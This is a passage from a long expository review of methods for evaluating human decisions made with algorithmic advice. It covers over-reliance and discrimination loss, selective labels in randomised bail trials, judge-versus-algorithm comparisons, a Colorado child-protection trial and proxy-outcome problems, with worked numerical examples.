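The ideal reliance level is 60%, so the person, at 70%, over-relies on the AI. To measure the resulting loss, Guo and colleagues calculate the best possible score at 70% reliance. Following the AI on all 60 clear photographs and 10 blurred ones would give 48 + 3 + 21 = 72 right answers, so the excess reliance loses 76 − 72 = 4 right answers. Guo and colleagues call the other 72 − 62 = 10 discrimination loss, the right answers lost by following the AI in the wrong cases.

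They express both losses as a share of the most that combining the two opinions could add. Always following the AI would give 60 right answers, and the ideal use of both opinions would give 76, so there are 16 to gain. Over-reliance loses 25% of those 16, and poor discrimination loses 63%. Telling this person to trust the AI less would address only the smaller loss.

Guo and colleagues found the same thing in real data. They reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. The original results had suggested that participants over-relied on the AI when they saw its explanations. Guo and colleagues also found that reliance was above the ideal level, but this reduced performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. Unless the loss from over-reliance is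 measured, the term may describe a problem that isn't worth fixing.

The ideal is hard to calculate when every case is different. With only two kinds of photograph, one can count how often the AI was right about each kind. But no two essays or criminal records are the same, so an ideal decision-maker fitted to the data can appear to get every case right. In the bird example, this would raise the ideal from 76 to 100 and count 24 errors against the person that nobody could have avoided. Guo and colleagues calculated the ideal this way for their main results, but reached the same conclusions after grouping similar cases.

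The method requires the same four facts about each case as Schemmer and colleagues' ratios. One of these is the correct answer, so researchers can't apply the method directly to bail or admissions decisions.

### Judging the strategy instead of the result

The usual definition of appropriate reliance, following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, can be unfair to people who can't tell them apart. Suppose a nurse reads a type of scan correctly 60% of the time and an AI does so 80% of the time. If the nurse can't check the AI's reading, the best strategy is to always defer to it, yet deferring will still count as over-reliance in the 20% of cases where the AI is wrong.

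*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes separate names for the two standards. Outcome-graded reliance depends on whether the advice turned out to be right in that case, while strategy-graded reliance depends on whether deferring was a sensible policy given what the person could know. A hospital can apply the strategy-graded standard to the nurse without knowing this patient's true diagnosis, but it needs the two accuracy rates for scans of this kind, perhaps from an earlier study.

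The two standards differ less when people can check the advice. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that claims a maze has a way out. A person who sees only the claim must trust it or solve the maze, but a person who sees the route can verify it in seconds. In only five of the 29 experimental results they list on AI explanations did people working with the AI clearly do better than either alone, and those were the five where the explanation helped people verify the answer. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations counted as helping. An admissions officer could verify that an applicant won a prize the AI mentions, but not that the applicant should be admitted.

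Bail data show that the right strategy can differ between decision-makers. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used statistical methods to handle the missing outcomes of detained people, and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A 2023 version of the paper reports that the other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant private information. If preventing misconduct before trial were all that mattered, most of these judges should override less, but overriding less would make the best judges' decisions worse. You can't tell from a judge's override rate which group the judge belongs to.

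The used-car experiment shows how differently the standards can treat the same result. Its measure of "appropriate reliance" is simply the share of correct final decisions. This rose from 61.8% among people who saw only the AI's overall advice to 66.9% among people who also saw the partial assessments and explanations. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, the measure is

0.75 × (share of right advice followed) + 0.25 × (share of wrong advice rejected).

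| | Overall advice only | With assessments and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice followed | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Difference between the two | 11.6 points | 12.8 points |
| "Appropriate reliance" | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People followed more of both the right and the wrong advice. The third row shows that they were hardly any better at telling the two apart. The score rose because there was three times as much right advice as wrong advice. If the AI had been right only half the time and people had behaved the same way, the score would have risen from 55.8% to 56.4%. Someone who always agreed with the AI would have scored 75%, well above either group.

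The extra information made over-reliance worse by the outcome-graded standard, because people accepted more wrong advice. It helped by the strategy-graded standard, because people who are right less than 75% of the time and can't spot the AI's errors ought to follow it more. Both descriptions are correct. A company that wants more accurate valuations might be content with this result, but one that employs people to catch the AI's mistakes should worry that they accepted more of them. Reporting separately how often people follow right advice and wrong advice lets readers apply either standard.

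### Beliefs and incentives

All these benchmarks treat advice as information. But an official may follow a recommendation without believing it, because departing from it is risky. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a judge who decides whether to release or detain someone. Let detaining a person who would have behaved well cost 1 unit, and let releasing a person who then misbehaves cost 4. If p is the judge's estimate of the chance of misbehaviour, release has an expected cost of 4p and detention has an expected cost of 1 − p. Release is better when p is at most

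1/(1 + 4) = 20%.

Now suppose the algorithm recommends detention, and the judge would face criticism for ignoring it if the person misbehaved. If the criticism is as bad for the judge as 5 more units of cost, the judge will release only when p is at most

1/(1 + 4 + 5) = 10%.

Suppose a judge puts someone's risk at 15% after accounting for all the information in the recommendation. For society, the expected loss is 0.15 × 4 = 0.60 from release and 0.85 from detention, so release is better. But the judge's own expected loss from release is 0.15 × 9 = 1.35, so the judge detains. The judge has weighed the evidence perfectly and is acting rationally. Detention is an over-response only if it is evaluated by society's losses instead of the judge's.

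Training judges in what the algorithm can and can't predict wouldn't help this judge, whose beliefs are already correct. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the designer could have the algorithm recommend detention less often, or make no recommendation when it is unsure, so that the judge returns to the 20% threshold in those cases. A court could also reduce the penalty for a reasonable override. Some agencies deliberately make overrides harder, as Allegheny County does by requiring a supervisor's approval, and a strong response to the algorithm may be what their managers wanted.

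Judicial elections offer some evidence that incentives affect how judges respond to algorithmic advice, since they change what a judge has to lose but not the information the algorithm uses. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) compares judges who faced re-election with those who did not. The data cover 38,953 bail hearings and 55 judges, 17 of whom were up for re-election in 2017. According to the online appendix, the algorithm recommended detention in 20% of cases, and judges released 67% of those defendants before trial anyway. Just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, but their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards.

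A change in beliefs about the algorithm is an unlikely explanation for this, because judges would have had to gain confidence in it before the vote and lose it soon after. But the study doesn't prove that the recommendation itself had more influence, because judges facing voters may have become stricter with anyone who looked dangerous, and many of those people would have had a recommendation to detain. To separate these explanations, a court would have to hide the recommendation in some hearings before an election.

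Angelova and colleagues also found little change in misconduct before trial, and conclude that public scrutiny of this kind doesn't lead judges to use the algorithm more effectively. The small change is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Judges up for re-election heard about 865 cases a quarter, of which about 173 had a recommendation to detain. Detaining an extra 10% of those 173 people could have lowered the overall misconduct rate by at most 2 percentage points, even if all of those extra detainees would have misbehaved.

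A researcher can test for incentives more directly by asking officials for both their estimate of the risk and their decision. If a recommendation changes the decision but not the estimate, the official is probably responding to the consequences of disagreeing. Collecting the estimates anonymously would help, because officials might otherwise adjust them to justify their decisions. In an exercise with invented cases, the researcher could also randomise whether a supervisor will see the overrides. If officials follow the same advice more often when a supervisor is watching, at least part of their response comes from incentives.

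## Judging decision quality when outcomes are seen only for some cases

The most informative of these benchmarks compare decisions to the correct answers, but bail courts learn those answers only for the people they release. This is called the selective labels problem, and collecting more records of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

When outcomes are seen only for the people a judge releases, the share of them who go on to offend is a misleading measure of decision quality. Suppose that share falls from 14% to 12% once the judge starts seeing a risk score. The score may have helped the judge choose better, or the judge may have started detaining more people, including many who would not have offended. Researchers also can't safely use released people with similar records to estimate what the detained people would have done, because the judge may have detained them for reasons that the records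 omit.

### The change in errors without the number of errors

Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a randomised trial can still reveal how much advice changes the error rate. They count two kinds of error: releasing someone who then offends, and detaining someone who would not have offended if released. Suppose a trial has 1,000 cases in each group, with these results:

| | Without advice | With advice | Change |
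|---|---|---|---|
| Released and offended | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Released and did not offend | 600 | 620 | +20 |
| Detained | 300 | 290 | −10 |

Wrongful releases can be counted directly, and they fell by 10 with advice. Wrongful detentions are harder to count because nobody knows how many of the detained people would have offended. But the random draw gives both groups the same mix of people, apart from chance, so both contain the same number, N, who would not offend if released. The judge released 600 of these people without advice and 620 with it, so the wrongful detentions were N − 600 and N − 620. Whatever N is, advice reduced wrongful detentions by 20. Together with the 10 fewer wrongful releases, that makes 30 fewer errors per 1,000 cases, a fall of 3 percentage points in the misclassification rate.

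N is unknown, but it must be at least 620, because the judge released that many such people in the group with advice, and at most 900, because 100 people in the group without advice offended.

| N | Wrongly detained, without advice | Wrongly detained, with advice | Error rate, without advice | Error rate, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 20 | 0 | 12% | 9% |
| 700 | 100 | 80 | 20% | 17% |
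| 900 | 300 | 280 | 40% | 37% |

The fall is 3 points in every row, but it could be a quarter of all errors or less than a tenth of them.

In general,

change in error rate = change in P(released, offended) − change in P(released, did not offend),

which here is (9% − 10%) − (62% − 60%) = −3 points. Both terms on the right involve only people the judge released.

Even without the formula, one can see that the advice helped in this example, because the judge released more people and there were fewer offences. The formula is more useful when the two errors move in opposite directions. Suppose that in the group with advice, 90 people offended after release and 580 didn't. Wrongful releases would fall by 10 and wrongful detentions would rise by 20. If a wrongful detention is c times as bad as a wrongful release, the total loss changes by −10 + 20c per 1,000 cases, so the advice helps only if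 c is below one half.

The method can also assign a loss to correct decisions, as Ben-Michael and colleagues show in an appendix to an earlier draft. Jail costs money and disrupts lives even when the person would have offended. In the original example, the advice led to 10 more detentions of people who would have offended. If each of these detentions counts as a loss of 0.3 and each error as a loss of 1, the total loss falls by 27 per 1,000 cases instead of 30.

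### How the assumptions can fail

The subtraction requires both groups to contain the same share of people who would not offend if released, because any difference shifts the result by the same amount. If the group with advice contained 20 more such people per 1,000, the apparent reduction in wrongful detentions would disappear. In Dane County, the last digit of the case number determined whether the judge received the printout. Imai and colleagues explain that only the clerk who assigned the numbers knew which were pending, so prosecutors couldn't time a filing to get the printout or avoid it. In a court where lawyers could predict the next number, they could time their filings and make the groups differ.

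The advice must also affect people's behaviour only through the recorded decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues give the example of a judge who tells an arrestee what the algorithm recommended, which changes what the arrestee does. A more likely failure is that the advice changes the conditions of release, a possibility Imai and colleagues mention. Suppose the judge releases the same people but, because of the advice, orders monitoring that prevents ten offences. The number who offend after release falls from 100 to 90, and the number released who don't offend rises from 600 to 610. The formula then gives a 2-point fall in the error rate, although no decision to release or detain has changed. It counts each prevented offence twice, as a wrongful release avoided and as a wrongful detention avoided.

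The assumption of no interference can fail in the ways already described, for instance if the judge has learned from earlier printouts. It can also fail because the decision in one case affects the outcome in another. When two friends are in court for the same burglary, releasing one may affect whether the other offends again.

In exchange, the researcher doesn't have to assume anything about how the judge decides. The subtraction is still valid if the judge relies on something that isn't in the data, such as a police report, a lawyer's remark or a hunch.

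### Accuracy in Dane County

The judge in Dane County chose between a signature bond and cash bail, so the two errors there are slightly different. The judge can grant a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime, or require cash bail from someone who would not have committed a new crime on a signature bond. Many people pay cash bail and go home, so the court does see how they behave, but only under cash bail.

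Ben-Michael and colleagues show their accuracy results only as a graph. *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by coauthor Shin, gives the numbers behind the graph, adjusted for the recorded facts of each case.

| Outcome | Change with the printout, in points | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond followed by a new crime | +1.8 | 1.8 | −1.8 to +5.4 |
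| Unnecessary cash bail | +2.4 | 2.2 | −1.9 to +6.7 |
| All errors | +4.2 | 3.6 | −2.8 to +11.2 |

Errors were more common with the printout in all three estimates, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the misclassification rate as unchanged and the estimates as relatively precise. That seems too strong, because the interval for all errors includes a rise of 11 points, though it narrowly excludes an improvement as large as the 3 points in the invented example. They also found no significant improvement for missed hearings or violent crimes.

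The total is imprecise because the formula counts chance differences in offending twice, as it did the effect of monitoring. If a few more people on signature bonds happen to offend in one group, the formula adds to both kinds of error, so the differences don't cancel. With this much noise, a trial would need about 21,000 cases, which would give a standard error of about 1.1 points, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point change. The Dane County data contain 1,891 cases. Shin warns that they cover only half of the trial's cases and half of the follow-up period, and serve to illustrate the method. The complete data will narrow these intervals, but probably not enough to detect a modest improvement.

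### Why the algorithm alone gets only a range

The subtraction can't show whether a court would do better to let the algorithm decide, because the trial had no group of hearings in which the algorithm's recommendation took effect automatically.

When the judge and the algorithm agree, they are right or wrong together, so only their disagreements affect the comparison. If the algorithm recommends cash bail and the judge grants a signature bond, the person's later behaviour shows which of them was right. But if the algorithm recommends a signature bond and the judge requires cash bail, we don't see how the person would have behaved on a signature bond. This happened in 89 of the 943 hearings without the printout. All of those 89 people might have stayed out of trouble, or none of them, so the difference between the algorithm's error rate and the judge's could lie anywhere in a range 2 × 89/943,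 or about 19 percentage points, wide.

Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow this range by combining the two groups. Some of the people who would have had to pay cash bail without the printout have counterparts in the other group who received signature bonds, and the court knows what those counterparts did. Using those outcomes and the recorded facts reduces the width of the range to 12 points. According to the figures Shin gives, the algorithm alone would have made 2.7 to 14.7 points more errors than the unaided judge, before allowing for sampling error.

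| Error | Algorithm alone compared with the judge alone, in points |
|---|---|
| Signature bond followed by a new crime | −4.0 to +2.0 |
| Unnecessary cash bail | +6.7 to +12.7 |
| All errors | +2.7 to +14.7 |

The increase in unnecessary cash bail is statistically significant, but the increase in errors overall is not. Ben-Michael and colleagues say that the algorithm alone is less accurate than the judge, but their test shows that the judge's decisions are better only if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one new crime. If the two errors are equally bad, the test is inconclusive.

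The result is also weak evidence that the algorithm is worse at recognising risky people. The algorithm recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the unaided judge imposed it in 25%. Anyone who imposes cash bail that much more often will probably impose it unnecessarily more often, however well they rank people by risk. The county could adjust the formula to recommend cash bail less often, which might change the comparison considerably.

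The same method can compare the judge with any rule that a computer can apply to old case files. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried this with Llama 3, an early open language model, and its recommendations were also much harsher than the judge's decisions.

### Safe, preventable and risky cases

So far, the right decision has depended only on what a person would do if released. By that standard, it is correct to detain someone who would offend even if detained, although detention prevents nothing. Imai and colleagues therefore also consider what the person would do if detained, and sort cases into three types, which statisticians call principal strata.

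| Type | If released | If detained | What helpful advice should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No offence | No offence | Reduce detention |
| Preventable | Offence | No offence | Increase detention |
| Risky | Offence | Offence | Depends on the costs of detention |

Risky cases may be less rare than they sound, because "detained" here means only that the judge required cash bail. In the data that Imai and colleagues analysed, about 30% of the people with cash bail below $1,000 committed a new crime, compared with 29% of those with a signature bond. The judge presumably required cash bail from people who seemed more dangerous, so it may have prevented some crimes, though it plainly didn't prevent all of them.

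Sorting cases this way also requires assuming monotonicity, which means that detention never causes an offence. Without this assumption there would be a fourth type, people who offend only if detained. Imai and colleagues point out that the assumption could fail if raising the money for bail put someone under enough financial strain to commit a crime.

If advice is provided at random and affects the outcome only through the decision, and if no interference and monotonicity also hold, a trial shows the direction in which the advice changed decisions for each type of case, but only a range for the size of the change. In the invented trial, if we assume for simplicity that detention prevents every offence, there are no risky cases. Total offences fell from 100 to 90, so with the advice the judge must have detained ten more people whose offences were preventable. Between 100 and 380 of the 1,000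 cases are preventable, so detention in this group rose by between 2.6 and 10 percentage points. The other 620 to 900 cases are safe, and 20 fewer of these people were detained, a fall of between 2.2 and 3.2 points.

To get a single figure, Imai and colleagues assume that, among people with the same recorded facts and the same printout status, the judge's decision is unrelated to which type a person is. Statisticians call this unconfoundedness. It lets a researcher use released people to estimate what detained people would have done if released, and vice versa. Suppose that among people with a particular record, 30% of those released offend and 5% of those detained do. Then 5% of people with that record are risky cases, 25% (30% − 5%) are preventable and 70% are safe. To estimate the printout's effect on preventable cases, the researcher repeats this for every kind of record, then compares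 detention rates with and without the printout, giving more weight to records with many preventable cases.

The assumption is much stronger than random provision, because nobody randomises the judge's decision. The judge in Dane County always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard about the person's job, family and time in the community, none of which is in the data. If the judge detained people whose police reports looked worst, the detained people were more dangerous than released people with the same record, and the 25% estimate of the preventable share is too low.

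Researchers can sometimes tell from the data that the assumption is false. If detained people with a certain record offended more often than released people with the same record, the estimated preventable share would be negative, which is impossible. But plausible shares don't prove the assumption, so Imai and colleagues also calculate how their results would change if unrecorded facts influenced both the decision and the person's behaviour to various degrees.

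They found suggestive evidence that the printout made the judge stricter with risky men. Any estimate of the size of such effects depends on the assumption about the judge's information, and it is hard to rely much on an estimate from a court where so much of that information is missing from the data. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method avoids the assumption but can't distinguish a detention that prevents a crime from one that doesn't.

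### Judges who see similar defendants

Some courts will never withhold advice at random. Angelova and colleagues studied a large mid-Atlantic city where every judge saw the algorithm's scores and recommendation, and asked whether judges improve on the algorithm when they override it. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. They define misconduct as missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

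Judges differ in how many defendants they release, and those released by a stricter judge may commit less misconduct simply because there are fewer of them. The researchers therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, they compare the judge's decisions with releasing the 80% who have the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does will match it, regardless of how many the judge releases.

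Judges detained some of the people the algorithm would have released, so the outcomes of releasing those people were never observed. They can still be estimated because the court's rota assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each kind of shift. Judges therefore saw similar defendants, but they released different shares of them. The estimate takes four steps.

1. Pick a cut-off in the risk score and take everyone at or below it, such as the roughly 84% of defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing.
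2. For each judge, calculate the share of this group that the judge released, and the misconduct rate among those people.
3. Fit a straight line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. A judge who released everyone would leave no outcomes missing, so the height of the line there estimates the misconduct rate for the whole group. For instance, if the rate is 12% for judges who release 85% of the group and 13% for those who release 95%, the line reaches 13.5% at full release.
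4. Repeat this for other cut-offs and join up the results. This gives the algorithm an estimated misconduct rate at every release rate from about 70% to 100%, which the researchers can subtract from each judge's actual rate.

In the real data, the line gives a misconduct rate of 13.8% for people with a release recommendation and 14.7% for all defendants, with standard errors of 0.8 and 1.0 points. After correcting for noise in the individual judges' results, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of 6.1 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 78% to 100%. On average, the judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 points (15%) higher than the algorithm's would have at the same release rates. The version published in 2025 keeps the 90% figure.

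### How far to trust the line

All of the study's inferences about detained people come from the line. When Angelova and colleagues dropped the line and made only best-case and worst-case assumptions about these people, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, and used best-case and worst-case assumptions for the few people beyond that point, the share was at least 87%. This is reassuring, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line didn't have to be extended far.

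It could still mislead if lenient judges are also better at recognising risk. The people they release would then misbehave unusually rarely, which would lower the line at the lenient end and make the algorithm look better than it is.

The study also reports that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random. This is a much weaker result. Its standard error is 14 points, and it has a surprising implication. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those people misbehaved. If the rate for everyone would have been 14.7%, the rate for the detained 17% would have been

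(14.7 − 0.83 × 15.9) / 0.17 = 8.8%.

So the people judges detained would have been little more than half as likely to misbehave as those they released, even though the detained group had higher risk scores. Another way of fitting the line gives a rate of 13.5% for all defendants, which implies only about 2% for those detained. Judges may well be bad at choosing whom to detain, but it is hard to believe they are that bad. If the true rate for all defendants were 15.9%, little more than one standard error above the estimate, the average judge would do exactly as well as chance.

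The comparison with the algorithm is more robust, and a rough check that doesn't use the line supports it. The algorithm recommended release for about 84% of defendants, almost the same share as the judges released. Among defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and judges did release, the published figures imply a misconduct rate of about 14.3%. For the algorithm to have done as badly as the judges, whose rate was 15.9%, the defendants whom judges detained against its recommendation would have needed a rate of about 27%, nearly twice the 14.3%. Unless judges were very good at spotting dangerous people with low scores, the average judge did worse than the algorithm.

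Some evidence about the judges avoids the problem of missing outcomes. Angelova and colleagues found that after a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, release rates for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points (standard error 1.7) over the judge's next four shifts. Such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant, so the drop suggests that judges respond to irrelevant information.

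Another objection is that judges may have aims other than reducing misconduct. The researchers reply that the law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They also weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, which changed the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm from 90% to 91%. When they analysed defendants separately by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, in every group at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. This makes it unlikely that judges were just favouring one of these groups, but it can't rule out aims that depend on differences within the groups, such as keeping people who care for children at home.

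The study also doesn't measure the effect of advice. Every judge saw the algorithm's recommendation, so a judge could do worse than the algorithm but still better than they would have done without the recommendation. The result doesn't contradict the one from Dane County, where the algorithm alone looked worse than the judge. The two places have different judges and algorithms, and the algorithm in the Dane County comparison could be much harsher than the judge, whereas this study compared them at the same release rate.

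### Agreeing on the outcome

All three methods require people to agree that the outcome the court records for released defendants is the right standard for judging the decision. Someone who thinks a missed hearing rarely justifies jail will reject an error count that treats detention as correct whenever the defendant would have missed a hearing, and better data on missed hearings would not change that person's mind.

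A researcher can apply the same arithmetic to an outcome that few people would accept as the standard for a good decision. For example, a university could randomise whether admissions officers see a score, then count how many admitted students graduate and how many drop out. The subtraction used for bail would then give the change in "errors", defined here as admitting someone who drops out or rejecting someone who would have graduated. The estimate would be valid if the assumptions held. But a selective university rejects thousands of applicants who would have graduated, and each of those rejections would count as a mistake under this standard.

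## Using substitutes when no true outcome exists

When a decision has no agreed right answer, analysts can score it against a substitute. They can count an admission as correct if the student graduates, check whether something bad later happens to the person, use a recorded fact in place of whatever the official was trying to judge, or ask experts for their own verdict on the case. A result based on any of these is only as reliable as the assumption that links the substitute to the quality of the decision.

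| Substitute | Example | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A later harm | Hospital visits after a child-protection referral | Better decisions reduce this harm, and the advice doesn't change how often it gets recorded |
| A proxy label | Medical costs, used for medical need | The proxy is seldom wrong, and its errors don't match those of the advice |
| An expert panel | Five radiologists' combined reading of an X-ray | The experts don't share a mistake, and the rule for combining their views matters little |

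### Hospital visits in a Colorado county

Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) used hospital records to evaluate a tool that helps workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Their trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 in one of Colorado's largest counties and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about six workers met each weekday morning to discuss new referrals and investigated roughly 30% of them. The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home within two years. It used the family's history with the agency but nothing about the current allegation. A random draw determined whether the team could see the score.

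Harm can take months to appear, and someone may report the same family again in the meantime. If each referral were randomised separately, teams would eventually see scores for many control families, and the two groups would become more alike. Grimon and Mills therefore randomised by mother, so a child normally stayed in the same group for the whole trial.

The researchers linked the children to statewide hospital records and counted six things: high-priority admissions, injuries, emergency visits that ordinary care could have prevented, visits related to drugs or other substances, assault or self-harm, and diagnosed maltreatment. They put the six counts on a common scale and averaged them into a harm index with a standard deviation of 1 in the control group. They started counting 30 days after the draw because an investigation can itself lead a child with an untreated condition to see a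 doctor.

Access to the tool lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). An earlier version of the paper gave 29%, but that figure seems to cover only children referred in the trial's first year, whose hospital records span a longer period. Grimon and Mills had not registered that subgroup in advance, so the 21% for all children is the better figure to quote.

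The average effect may depend on very few children. With the tool, about 20 fewer children were in the worst 1% of the index, where values ranged from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above the mean. If each group had about 2,340 children, 20 children at 5 standard deviations would be enough to shift the average by 0.04 standard deviations.

### Why the decisions alone could have looked like aversion

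An analyst who had only the county's decisions and the scores would have seen almost no effect, because teams investigated about as many children with the tool as without it. Splitting the cases by advice, which revealed the judge's response in Dane County, would not have helped, because the investigation rate was nearly the same at high and low scores, with or without the tool. Yet the score predicted later harm in the control group. The analyst might reasonably have concluded that workers were averse to the algorithm, meaning they gave an informative score less weight than it deserved.

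Grimon and Mills have withdrawn a finding from an earlier draft that teams with the tool investigated fewer high-scoring families, which would have suggested that workers were reacting against the score. The effect was small (p = 0.098), and they now consider it an artefact of the sample, which they trace to 544 "overflow" children for whom the teams did not use the tool.

The tool seems to have changed which children the teams investigated among those with similar scores. For example, if ten children score 20, a team might investigate three of them without the tool and a different three with it, leaving the investigation rate at 30%. Among uninvestigated children with a score of 20, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the control average without the tool and 0.1 above it with the tool (p = 0.07). The children the teams investigated had more recent injuries when the tool was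 available.

Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus on the new allegation. Words about timing and urgency appeared more often in meeting notes when the team had the tool (up 4.3 percentage points, p = 0.039), which gives this explanation some support. But the researchers can't rule out that a score of any value would have drawn the same attention to the family's history.

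Workers also had good reasons not to follow the score mechanically. State law requires them to investigate some allegations and not others, whatever the family's history. The agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the past year, so another visit might have added little.

Harm among the children whom teams did not investigate fell by about 0.06 standard deviations. These children make up about 70% of the sample, so they account for 0.7 × 0.06, or about 0.04, of the overall fall of 0.05. If their average harm fell because teams moved riskier children into the investigated group, then the investigations must have removed all of the extra risk those children brought with them, because harm in the investigated group did not rise. It would be surprising if a home visit and the services that sometimes follow it had such a large effect, so the true effect is probably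 nearer the small end of the 95% interval, which runs from almost zero to 0.1.

### What hospital records leave out

Hospital records can miss harm, because a child can be hungry or frightened for months without going to hospital, and they can include injuries that were accidents, such as a broken arm. Child protection also has aims that no health record covers, such as sparing families an intrusive investigation without good cause. In a separate result relevant to this aim, the trial found that teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, while the rates were similar with the tool. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23.

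The Colorado tool looks less beneficial in the agency's own records than in the hospital data. Later referrals fell by about 5%, which could easily be due to chance. Referrals from the police fell by 12.5% and those from educators rose by 7.6%, but neither change was significant. An analyst who judged the tool by later referrals would therefore have found no clear benefit. In Northampton County, Baron and colleagues found that a similar tool reduced later referrals.

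Death is an undisputed harm, but it can be too rare or have too many other causes to show the effect of advice. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, while a hospital system introduced an AI tool. Radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots the tool flagged, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the tool was good or stopped checking it. Mortality did not change, which the researchers take as a sign that the tool improved workflow without making outcomes worse.

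Mortality would hardly have changed even if the tool had made diagnoses worse. Suppose 5% of the patients have a clot, the tool changes the diagnosis for one in ten of those, and a wrong diagnosis adds 10 percentage points to the risk of death. If every change turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one, mortality would rise by only 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.05 percentage points. With a death rate of 5%, even a randomised comparison of 100,000 scans could reliably detect only changes of about 0.4 points or more.

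### Wrong labels and missing labels

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a causal diagram to separate two outcomes that researchers often treat as one. The target, Y*, is what the decision-maker cares about, such as a patient's medical need. The proxy, Y, is something an organisation records, such as the cost of the patient's care.

When re-arrest serves as a proxy for reoffending, a record can be wrong because a released person may commit a crime that the police never solve. This measurement error is separate from the selective labels problem. A court that released everyone would have a record for every defendant, but some of the records would still be wrong. The subtraction that Ben-Michael and colleagues devised for bail trials deals with missing records but assumes that the existing ones are correct.

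Measurement error can also occur when the decision doesn't affect the outcome. A moderator's decision doesn't change whether an online comment is toxic, but the people who label comments for toxicity may still make mistakes.

When the decision affects the outcome, it can move the target and the proxy in opposite directions. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a treatment programme that improves patients' health but raises their medical costs. Advice that increased the enrolment of sick patients would look harmful to an analyst who used costs as a proxy for health.

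The Oracle Test is a thought experiment recommended for spotting problems with a proxy early. The developer imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and asks what could still go wrong. For example, a perfect forecast of re-arrest would still miss every crime the police never solve. Better predictions can't fix that, so the developer would need a different proxy.

### Advice trained on the proxy that judges it

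A shared proxy can make advice look helpful when it isn't. Suppose nurses choose which of 100 patients to enrol in a programme for people with high medical need. Need and cost match for 80 patients. Another ten have high need but low costs, perhaps because they rarely see a doctor, and ten have high costs but not high need. The nurses are right about 80% of the patients in each group. They then get a tool that recommends enrolling everyone with high costs, and they follow its advice in half of the cases where they would have disagreed with it.

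| Patients | Number | Enrolled without advice | Enrolled with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need care, high costs | 40 | 32 | 36 |
| Need care, low costs | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| No need, high costs | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| No need, low costs | 40 | 8 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Judged by costs, the number of right decisions rises from 68 to 84 with the advice. Judged by need, it stays at 80, because the advice corrects eight wrong decisions and makes eight right ones wrong. Patients who need care but have low costs lose half of their places.

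The tool in this example predicts costs perfectly, so accuracy measured by cost is just the agreement rate under another name. It must rise whenever the nurses follow the advice more. For a less accurate tool, let s be the share of all decisions that the advice changes to match its recommendation, and let q be the share of those changes that also match the proxy. Then

change in measured accuracy = s × q − s × (1 − q) = s(2q − 1).

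This is positive when q is above one half, as it usually will be for a tool trained on the proxy. The change in true accuracy follows the same formula, with q replaced by the share of changes that match the target. In the example, s is 16%, q is 1, and half of the changes match actual need.

The same circularity could arise in admissions. Lee and colleagues' models predicted the university's own decisions, so an analyst who used a similar prediction as the standard would rate officers' decisions as better for following the score. The Colorado trial avoids this because the tool's developers trained it to predict removals from home and did not have the hospital records.

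Guerdan and colleagues suggest testing a proxy by training a model on it and checking how well the model predicts other outcomes that experts consider reasonable. They call this method outcome cross-validation. The method is less convincing when the outcomes share a source of error. For example, arrests and convictions will both be high in a neighbourhood that the police patrol heavily.

They also recommend sensitivity analysis, which calculates how much measurement error would overturn a result. In the nurses' case, the apparent gain of 16 right decisions disappears if the cost-based measure is wrong for eight of the 16 patients whose decisions changed.

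### Building a standard from expert opinion

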